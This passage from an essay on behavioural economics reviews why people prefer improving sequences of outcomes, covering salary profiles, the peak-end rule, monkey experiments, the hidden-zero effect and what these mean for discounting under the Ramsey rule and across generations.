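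Dawson and Johnson illustrate this with a coin toss to win or lose $100, resolved after three periods. Suppose anticipation in each period is worth 5% of an outcome's expected value. Savoring the possible gain adds 7.5 and dreading the possible loss subtracts 7.5, so the wait makes no difference. If dread counts double, it subtracts 15, and the person would accept a prize of $85 instead of $100 to have the toss resolved immediately.

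Choices about gambles provide some evidence for this. Read and Loewenstein, in *Time and Decision*, describe a study by Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman in which people were more willing to delay learning the outcome of attractive gambles than of unattractive ones. Dawson and Johnson also found that people with a larger gap between dread and savoring scored lower on a patience questionnaire, but only by about one point out of 100 for each standard deviation. The questionnaire asked about things like diet, spending and chores, so it doesn't test the mechanism directly.

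### Getting used to a salary

Adaptation is an explanation specific to sequences. If people's reference point moves towards what they have recently experienced, a rising series gives them repeated gains and a falling one repeated losses. Loss aversion then makes the falling series look even worse.

Frederick and Loewenstein cite a survey in which 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The totals are the same, but the falling salary pays more of it early, when the worker could save it and earn interest. Suppose a worker starts with a reference point of $25,000 and adapts fully to each year's pay before the next year begins.

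| Pay | Changes from the reference point | Sum | Sum with losses counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 | −2, +1, +1, +1, +1 | +2 | 0 |
| 27, 26, 25, 24, 23 | +2, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −2 | −6 |

The rising salary comes out ahead by 4 even without loss aversion. Loss aversion widens the gap to 6, so most of it comes from adaptation.

Loewenstein and Prelec point out that this explanation has two versions. People might imagine living through each sequence and correctly predict that cuts would hurt. Or they might see a list of ups and downs and dislike the downs, without thinking about how they would feel. Only the first version clearly gives people a good reason to choose the rising salary.

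Some experiments suggest that people overestimate contrast effects, in which something seems better because it follows something worse. Frederick and Loewenstein cite a study in which people who ate two jellybeans in a row expected a contrast effect but didn't experience one. In another, people didn't enjoy an average song more after a worse song than after a better one. If there is no contrast effect between consecutive songs, it is hard to believe that a Greek dinner makes a French dinner taste better a month later.

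Salaries may be different. The British data suggest that people feel declines in their finances about twice as strongly as improvements. But a decline also leaves people with less money to spend, so the data don't isolate the effect of adaptation. A simple dislike of declines also doesn't explain the lobster answers.

### What if people see the decline coming?

The salary calculation assumes that the reference point follows past pay. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) assume instead that the reference point is what people expected. In their model, people feel gains and losses when their beliefs about present or future consumption change, and bad news hurts more than good news pleases. A worker who has always known that pay will fall from 27 to 23 gets no bad news when it does, and so feels no loss. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their model doesn't predict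 the preference for rising profiles found in surveys.

Their model can even produce falling consumption. Suppose someone plans to spend equal amounts in two periods. Spending a little more than planned in the first period would be a pleasant surprise but bad news about the second. If losses count twice as much as gains, but news about the next period has less than half the weight of news about the present, the pleasure outweighs the bad news. The person therefore could not stick to the equal plan and would spend more in the first period than in the second.

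People may prefer a rising salary because they expect salaries to rise. Read and Loewenstein describe work by Gretchen Chapman, who proposed that people want sequences similar to the one they consider normal, or perhaps improving slightly faster. If a worker expects 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 and compares each year's pay with the amount expected, a salary that follows this sequence brings no gains or losses. The same amounts in reverse order bring differences of +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4, which sum to zero, or to −6 if losses count double. This could explain why people prefer rising pay, but it explains the dinner choices less well, because there is no obvious reason to expect free meals to get better.

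### Judging a sequence by its end

Memory could also lead people to prefer improvement. Many tasks show a recency effect, in which the most recent items have the most influence on what people recall and how they judge it. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that if people evaluate a sequence by imagining themselves looking back on it, they will give its last outcomes too much weight. Frederick and Loewenstein add that people might want a good ending because they will enjoy remembering it, but they think this motive is rare.

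Kahneman and his colleagues proposed that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, a pattern they called the peak-end rule. In one experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In a longer trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in slightly warmer water for another 30 seconds. People generally preferred the longer trial, even though the extra 30 seconds only added discomfort.

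*Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* (Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues, 2014) tested for similar effects in three rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey received five squirts of fluid, half a second apart, and then chose between a repeat of that series and a familiar series of five equal squirts. By varying the size of the equal squirts, the researchers could estimate how much the monkey valued the first series.

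The monkeys valued a rising series (1,2,3,4,6) more than a flat one with the same total, and the flat one more than a falling series (6,4,3,2,1). When the researchers chose the squirts at random, later squirts influenced the monkeys' choices more than earlier ones. But when the same monkeys chose between single rewards, they discounted delayed ones in the usual way, much like the students who wanted a single French dinner early.

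Adding a small squirt at the end made a series less attractive. The monkeys preferred (2,2,2,8) to (2,2,2,8,1), although the second contains more fluid. They would have this preference if they judged a series by its average, which the extra squirt lowers from 3.5 to 3. High peaks made a series more attractive only when the monkeys had to wait four seconds before choosing, which suggests that the peak effect depends on memory.

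Blanchard and colleagues think the monkeys may have wanted the most fluid and misjudged the totals because they focused too much on recent squirts. That would be a mistake about quantity rather than a taste for improvement. An earlier study found that monkeys preferred falling sequences. Blanchard and colleagues suspect those monkeys had too little training, since they completed only about 30 trials a day for three days, compared with at least 1,000 in the newer study. Each study used three animals, so the disagreement is still unresolved.

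It is also unclear how much of this applies to the surveys. The monkeys had just experienced the series they were judging, while survey respondents had every outcome in front of them and didn't need to rely on memory. Recency can explain their answers only if they imagined looking back on the outcomes. Still, seeing the parts as one series seems to matter for remembered experiences as well as for planned ones. Read and Loewenstein describe experiments by Dan Ariely and Gal Zauberman in which people judged unpleasant noises they had just heard. The preference for improvement was much weaker when the noise came in five separate bursts or when people had to evaluate each part separately.

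### Expecting the trend to continue

People may also read a sequence as the start of a longer one. Frederick and Loewenstein call this extrapolation. If the rising salary continues for two more years, it pays 28 and 29, while the falling one pays 22 and 21. Over seven years, the rising salary totals 182 and the falling one 168, so even someone who discounts future utility could sensibly choose the rising salary. Researchers often tell respondents not to assume that a trend will continue, but people may not believe that a declining salary is unrelated to their prospects.

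Extrapolation is a plausible explanation for salaries and health, but it works less well for the surveys described earlier. Two free dinners give people no reason to expect a third, and the aunt question explicitly ruled out further visits to the city. Unlike the other explanations, extrapolation doesn't conflict with discounted utility, because it implies that people are evaluating a different sequence from the one the researcher had in mind.

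### Reasons for rising, falling and flat sequences

Frederick and Loewenstein combine these explanations with the reasons for wanting other kinds of sequences, and list nine motives.

| Rising | Falling | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation and dread | Uncertainty about whether later outcomes will happen | Diminishing value of having more at once |
| Contrast effects | Opportunity cost, such as lost interest | Fairness between one's present and future selves |
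| Extrapolation | Pure time preference | A rule of thumb that says to divide things equally |

Several motives can affect the same choice, and how researchers ask the question influences which motives matter most. Someone who chooses a rising sequence may therefore still have pure time preference, if dread or an expected contrast outweighs it. Someone who chooses a falling sequence may care equally about utility at all times but want to earn interest or avoid the risk that later outcomes never arrive.

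## How should the preference affect discounting in long-run decisions?

Pay is the long-run decision in which the cost of preferring improvement is easiest to calculate. The survey in which 83% of respondents preferred a salary rising from $23,000 to $27,000 comes from Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*. Suppose pay changes by $1,000 a year, the first payment comes now and savings earn 5% interest. The falling salary pays $4,000 more in the first year and $2,000 more in the second, but $2,000 less in the fourth and $4,000 less in the fifth. Its advantage in present value, meaning the sum of money today that would be worth the same, is

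$$4{,}000+\frac{2{,}000}{1.05}-\frac{2{,}000}{1.05^3}-\frac{4{,}000}{1.05^4}\approx 886.$$

So the rising salary costs the worker about $886, or 0.7% of the $125,000 total. *The improving sequence effect on monetary sequences* (Garcia, Muñoz Torrecillas and Cruz Rambaud, 2020) lists the original options as six payments in steps of $800. That would make the cost about $1,212, still under 1%.

### Taking the falling salary and saving the difference

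Economists usually advise people to take the income with the highest present value, then save or borrow to spend it when they like. This applies even to people who want their standard of living to rise. A worker with the falling salary could save the extra money from the first two years, spend as much every year as the rising salary would allow, and have about $1,077 left at the end. Spread evenly, that is about $195 more to spend every year.

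Loewenstein and Sicherman explained this argument to their respondents, who still preferred the rising salary. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) suggest in *Time Discounting* that people may have doubted their self-control or been wary of what a declining wage meant. Doubting one's self-control is a good reason to choose the rising salary when it costs only $195 a year, because it forces someone who expects to spend whatever comes in to save. But if people chose it for that reason, we can infer little from their choice about how they weigh later utility.

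Garcia and colleagues asked 57 graduate students in business and accounting to rank eight ways of receiving €150,000 over six years. The students ranked a slight rise, constant pay and a moderate rise highest, with no significant differences among the three. A steep rise did no better than a slight fall. When 48 of the students later read arguments for falling, flat and rising pay, 60% chose rising pay. Their most common reason was future spending needs, which savings from a falling salary could also cover. Financial knowledge seems to affect the preference in some groups. Garcia and colleagues also review a study of 376 accounting students, in which the 85 who knew most about present value preferred falling pay and the others preferred rising pay.

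The source of the money also matters. In *How does the preference for increasing payments depend on the size*, Duffy, Smith and Woods (2015) offered 384 students six-year plans numbered from 1 (constant) to 6 (rising most steeply). When the constant plan paid $57,000 a year, students chose plan 3.2 on average if the money was wages and 2.5 if it came from a relative's lottery win. The average was higher for wages at all five pay levels. A general taste for improvement would apply equally to both sources, so part of the preference probably comes from what people expect of wages or what they think a raise implies about them.

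With small, unlabelled sums, the preference can reverse. Scholten and colleagues describe two studies with real payments in which 80% and 62% of participants preferred falling series, such as $32 and then $16, to rising ones with the same total.

### Allocating, matching and pricing

Most of the evidence for the preference comes from people who chose between ready-made sequences or rated them. Frederick and Loewenstein tried other ways of measuring what people want.

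They first asked 100 people waiting for jury duty to distribute 30 movies, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Of the resulting sequences, 47% were roughly flat, 27% declined and 26% improved. The split was almost the same when 90 MIT students distributed 20 events over five years, but these totals combine pleasures and pains, which people distributed very differently. Among the students, 56% put more of the headaches early, so that the sequence improved, while only 12% saved massages for later and 8% saved sushi dinners. Having people allocate the events themselves therefore removed most of the wish to save the best for last, but much less of the wish to get pain over with. This fits the evidence that dread is stronger than savoring.

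In a matching task, 181 Princeton students compared two labs that would pay them for a one-year study. One offered $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year. The other offered $1,000 now, and the students filled in the later payment that would make the two offers equally good. Anyone willing to give up money for a rising series should have written less than $2,000, but only four did. The average answer was $2,711, so they wanted an extra $1,711 in a year for giving up $1,000 now. But the question was about money, and anyone who can earn interest should ask for more than $2,000 even if they prefer experiences that improve.

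Frederick and Loewenstein also compared choosing with pricing. For dinners, they asked some people which order they preferred and others which they would pay more for. For unpleasant events, they asked which order people would choose and the smallest payment they would accept. The table shows the share who favoured having the worse event early.

| Events | When choosing | When pricing |
|---|---|---|
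| A Greek and a French dinner | 51% | 37% |
| Three unpleasant tasks on consecutive days | 73% | 19% |
| Eating three ounces of ketchup | 81% | 14% |

In the pricing version of the three tasks, 65% demanded the same amount for both orders. Those people might have had a preference that was too weak to be worth any money. A weak preference can't explain the ketchup answers, because most people who set different prices wanted more money to eat the ketchup today.

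Frederick and Loewenstein think that people who compare ready-made sequences mostly notice that one rises and the other falls, and rising seems better. Setting a price makes people think about interest and opportunity costs. Filling in a blank schedule makes it obvious that a better later year requires a worse earlier one. These other methods have their own biases, since a blank schedule can also lead people to divide things equally without much thought.

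When 140 students answered both the choice and pricing questions about the dinners, 131 gave consistent answers and about two-thirds favoured having the French dinner first. But 76% said they would pay more to have the French dinner first when the pricing question came first, compared with 56% when the choice question came first. People seem to have several partly formed views about the order of events, and the question affects which one they use.

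### Discounting in a person's own plans

Someone planning a career or retirement might try to measure their discount rate by choosing between single rewards and then apply it to the whole plan. This can fail because, as the dinner choices show, the rate that fits the single dinner predicts the wrong order for the pair. People also don't have one rate for everything. *Beyond Time Discounting* (Prelec and Loewenstein, 1997) cites purchases of household appliances that implied annual rates from 5% to 300%, depending on the appliance. In the allocation studies, how early people scheduled massages was almost uncorrelated with how early they scheduled headaches.

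Replacing a positive rate with a negative one would be just as wrong. Suppose someone's choice between two dinners implied that utility counts 2% more with each month of delay. At that rate, utility at the end of a 30-year plan would count about 1,250 times as much as utility now. The surveys don't support extending the preference this far, and in the aunt experiment it was already much weaker when the gap was half a year.

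Frederick and colleagues describe a survey about work, which found something similar over longer periods. On average, 228 respondents valued 20 extra good days this year as much as 21 next year or 40 in five years. That implies a discount rate of 5% over one year but 15% a year over five. The difference may be because two successive years evoke a stronger desire for improvement than two years further apart.

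For experiences, comparing whole plans makes more sense than looking for the right discount rate. A person can ask whether they will actually look forward to the later part or mind the decline, and whether they would still like the plan if they were planning from scratch. For income, present value is the better starting point, with an allowance for self-control.

Prelec and Loewenstein argue that people become more farsighted when they see outcomes as a sequence. The hidden-zero effect seems to support this. People choose "$150 in one year" over "$100 today" more often when the same options are written with their zeros, as "$0 today and $150 in one year" and "$100 today and $0 in one year". The effect replicates but is small. In *Stuck in Time*, a study of past and future gains and losses, stating the zeros explained 1.2% to 2.4% of the variation in discount rates.

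Researchers disagree about the cause. If people simply liked improvement, both zeros should make them more patient, because the later zero turns the $100 option into a falling sequence and the earlier zero turns the $150 option into a rising one. In the studies Scholten and colleagues cite, only the later zero has an effect. The 1993 model can explain this if a dislike of uneven sequences exactly cancels the appeal of the rising one, but that would be a big coincidence.

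The tradeoff model, in which people weigh total utility against how long it takes to accumulate, explains the asymmetry more easily. Adding the later zero lengthens the duration of the $100 option from nothing to half a year, while adding the earlier zero leaves the duration of the $150 option at one year. Scholten and colleagues found that the asymmetry came from the people whose choices best fitted this model. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* cites earlier work linking the hidden-zero effect to reward processing in the brain's striatum, but that link doesn't establish whether people are responding to the trend, the duration or the reminder that they will get nothing later.

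Loewenstein and Prelec cautioned in 1993 that people may not keep to a plan that defers the better outcomes. When the first Friday arrives, someone who has put the French dinner second might think only about that night's dinner. They might then want the French dinner right away, since most people wanted a single French dinner early.

### Saving lives over time

Public policies also produce sequences of outcomes, sometimes including deaths. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, asked 101 undergraduates to rate three ways of saving 24 lives: all this year, eight a year for three years, or all in the third year. Other versions involved lives lost, 600 lives, or a start date 15 years away. In each of the eight versions, 55% to 62% of students rated the even sequence highest, and 17% to 24% rated the improving one highest. Only two students gave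 ratings consistent with discounted utility in all eight.

Guyse and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider the preference for even sequences instead of applying the standard model. The survey only weakly supports this change. Students rated each option as a "distribution of lives", and that wording may have encouraged them to think about fairness. Every option also saved or lost the same number of lives, so the ratings don't show whether anyone would let one more person die to make the sequence even.

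Earlier studies that compared lives saved at two dates did find discounting. Guyse and colleagues cite one that estimated annual rates of 16.8% over five years and 3.8% over a century. Even at 3.8%, saving one life today would be worth as much as saving about 42 lives 100 years from now. As with the dinners, people's attitude to delay appears to change when they see a whole sequence.

### The Ramsey rule

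Economists often use the Ramsey rule to choose a discount rate for public projects whose benefits arrive far in the future. It takes its name from Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928. The rule is

$$r=\rho+\eta g,$$

where $r$ is the discount rate for consumption, $\rho$ is the rate of pure time preference and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person. The sensitivity $\eta$ is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. If $\rho$ is 1%, $\eta$ is 1.5 and $g$ is 2%, the discount rate is 4%, and a benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $20,000 today. With no pure time preference, the rate is 3% and the benefit is worth about $52,000. Most of the discounting in this example comes from the assumption that future people will be richer and will gain less from an extra dollar.

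A taste for improvement doesn't belong in either term of the Ramsey rule. Pure time preference weights each date regardless of what happens before or after it, while a taste for improvement depends on the whole sequence. The growth term depends on how much an extra dollar is worth at a given level of consumption, which the rule treats as the same whether someone became rich gradually or always was. Because the rule assumes that welfare is additively separable over time, including a taste for improvement would require a different measure of social welfare.

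The 1993 model is not a good basis for discounting in long-run decisions. Leaving aside spreading, it gives period $t$ of $n$ the weight $1+\beta\,(t-\tfrac{n+1}{2})$. With $\beta=0.1$, the weights over five weekends rise from 0.8 to 1.2, which seems reasonable. Over 100 years, the first year's weight would be −3.95, so making people better off that year would count as a loss. A smaller $\beta$ would avoid negative weights, but the right value would still depend on how many periods the analyst used and where the sequence ended.

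Adaptation could still matter for estimating how well off people will be. If people judge their income against what they had a few years earlier, extra income in 2050 would make them better off that year but also raise the standard by which they judge their income in 2055. An analyst could include this effect in each year's utility without giving later years any extra weight. Evidence about how people feel after their income changes would be more useful for this than their choices between salary charts.

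### From one life to many generations

Most reasons for wanting improvement apply only when one person lives through the whole sequence. Someone born in 2150 will not have adapted to the living standards of 2050, and no one will remember life in both years. People today may enjoy the thought that their descendants will prosper, but that pleasure is part of today's utility and doesn't make the descendants' own utility count for more.

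Generations overlap, and children may judge their lives by their parents' standard of living. This could be a reason to avoid a sharp decline within a few decades, but it gives no reason to prefer benefits in 300 years to the same benefits in 200.

Applying the preference to a whole society also raises a problem of fairness. A person who accepts lean early years for the sake of better later ones gets to enjoy them, but when a society does this over centuries, earlier generations make the sacrifice and later generations benefit. If the economy grows, those later generations are also richer.

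Of the nine motives for wanting rising, falling or flat sequences, those for flat sequences apply better to societies. One is the diminishing value of extra consumption, which the Ramsey rule already includes. Another is fairness, which is at least as plausible between people as between a person's present and future selves. Two reasons for wanting benefits early also apply to societies: the interest lost by waiting and the risk that later benefits never arrive.

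### What people prefer and what they should prefer

Even if people have a stable preference for improvement, it doesn't follow that they ought to act on it. Many economists treat discounting at a constant rate as the standard of rationality. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2021) builds the strongest case he can for that standard from two requirements and then rejects it.

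Consistency requires that people not reverse a preference just because time has passed, since others could exploit the reversal. Invariance requires that shifting the whole situation to a different date not change anyone's preferences, because caring about a date in itself is arbitrary. Together, these requirements imply stationarity, meaning that adding the same delay to two outcomes never changes which one a person prefers. With some technical assumptions, stationarity leads to constant discounting.

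Callender objects that there may be nobody around to exploit a reversal, and that people have good reasons to change their minds as their tastes and circumstances change. He also doubts that we can cleanly separate time from things that come with it, such as ageing. The objection most relevant to sequences is that people may reasonably care about patterns. For example, someone might not want fish two nights in a row, even if the second meal would taste just as good.

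The dinner surveys also asked about all the options at roughly the same time, so people who wanted a lone French dinner early but put it second in a pair hadn't changed their minds over time. They therefore hadn't shown the kind of inconsistency that others could exploit. Frederick and colleagues add that people don't usually regard such choices as mistakes, even when someone points out the pattern.

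When people stand by a choice, that is some evidence in favour of it, but not enough, because people also stood by the rising salary when the alternative would have let them spend more every year. An improving sequence is better for someone who will enjoy the wait or would suffer from a decline, but not for someone who chose it only because a rising line looked better on the page.

For public policy, the objection to caring about dates applies to favouring later benefits as well as earlier ones. Callender cites John Rawls, who held that something doesn't deserve more or less regard just because it comes earlier or later. An analyst who sets $\rho$ to zero on these grounds can't make it negative because people like to save the best for last. An analyst who makes it positive because people are impatient has to explain why answers about single rewards should count when answers about sequences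 don't. Callender's defence of individual discounting doesn't help much here, since he limits it to individuals and it relies partly on people ageing and dying.
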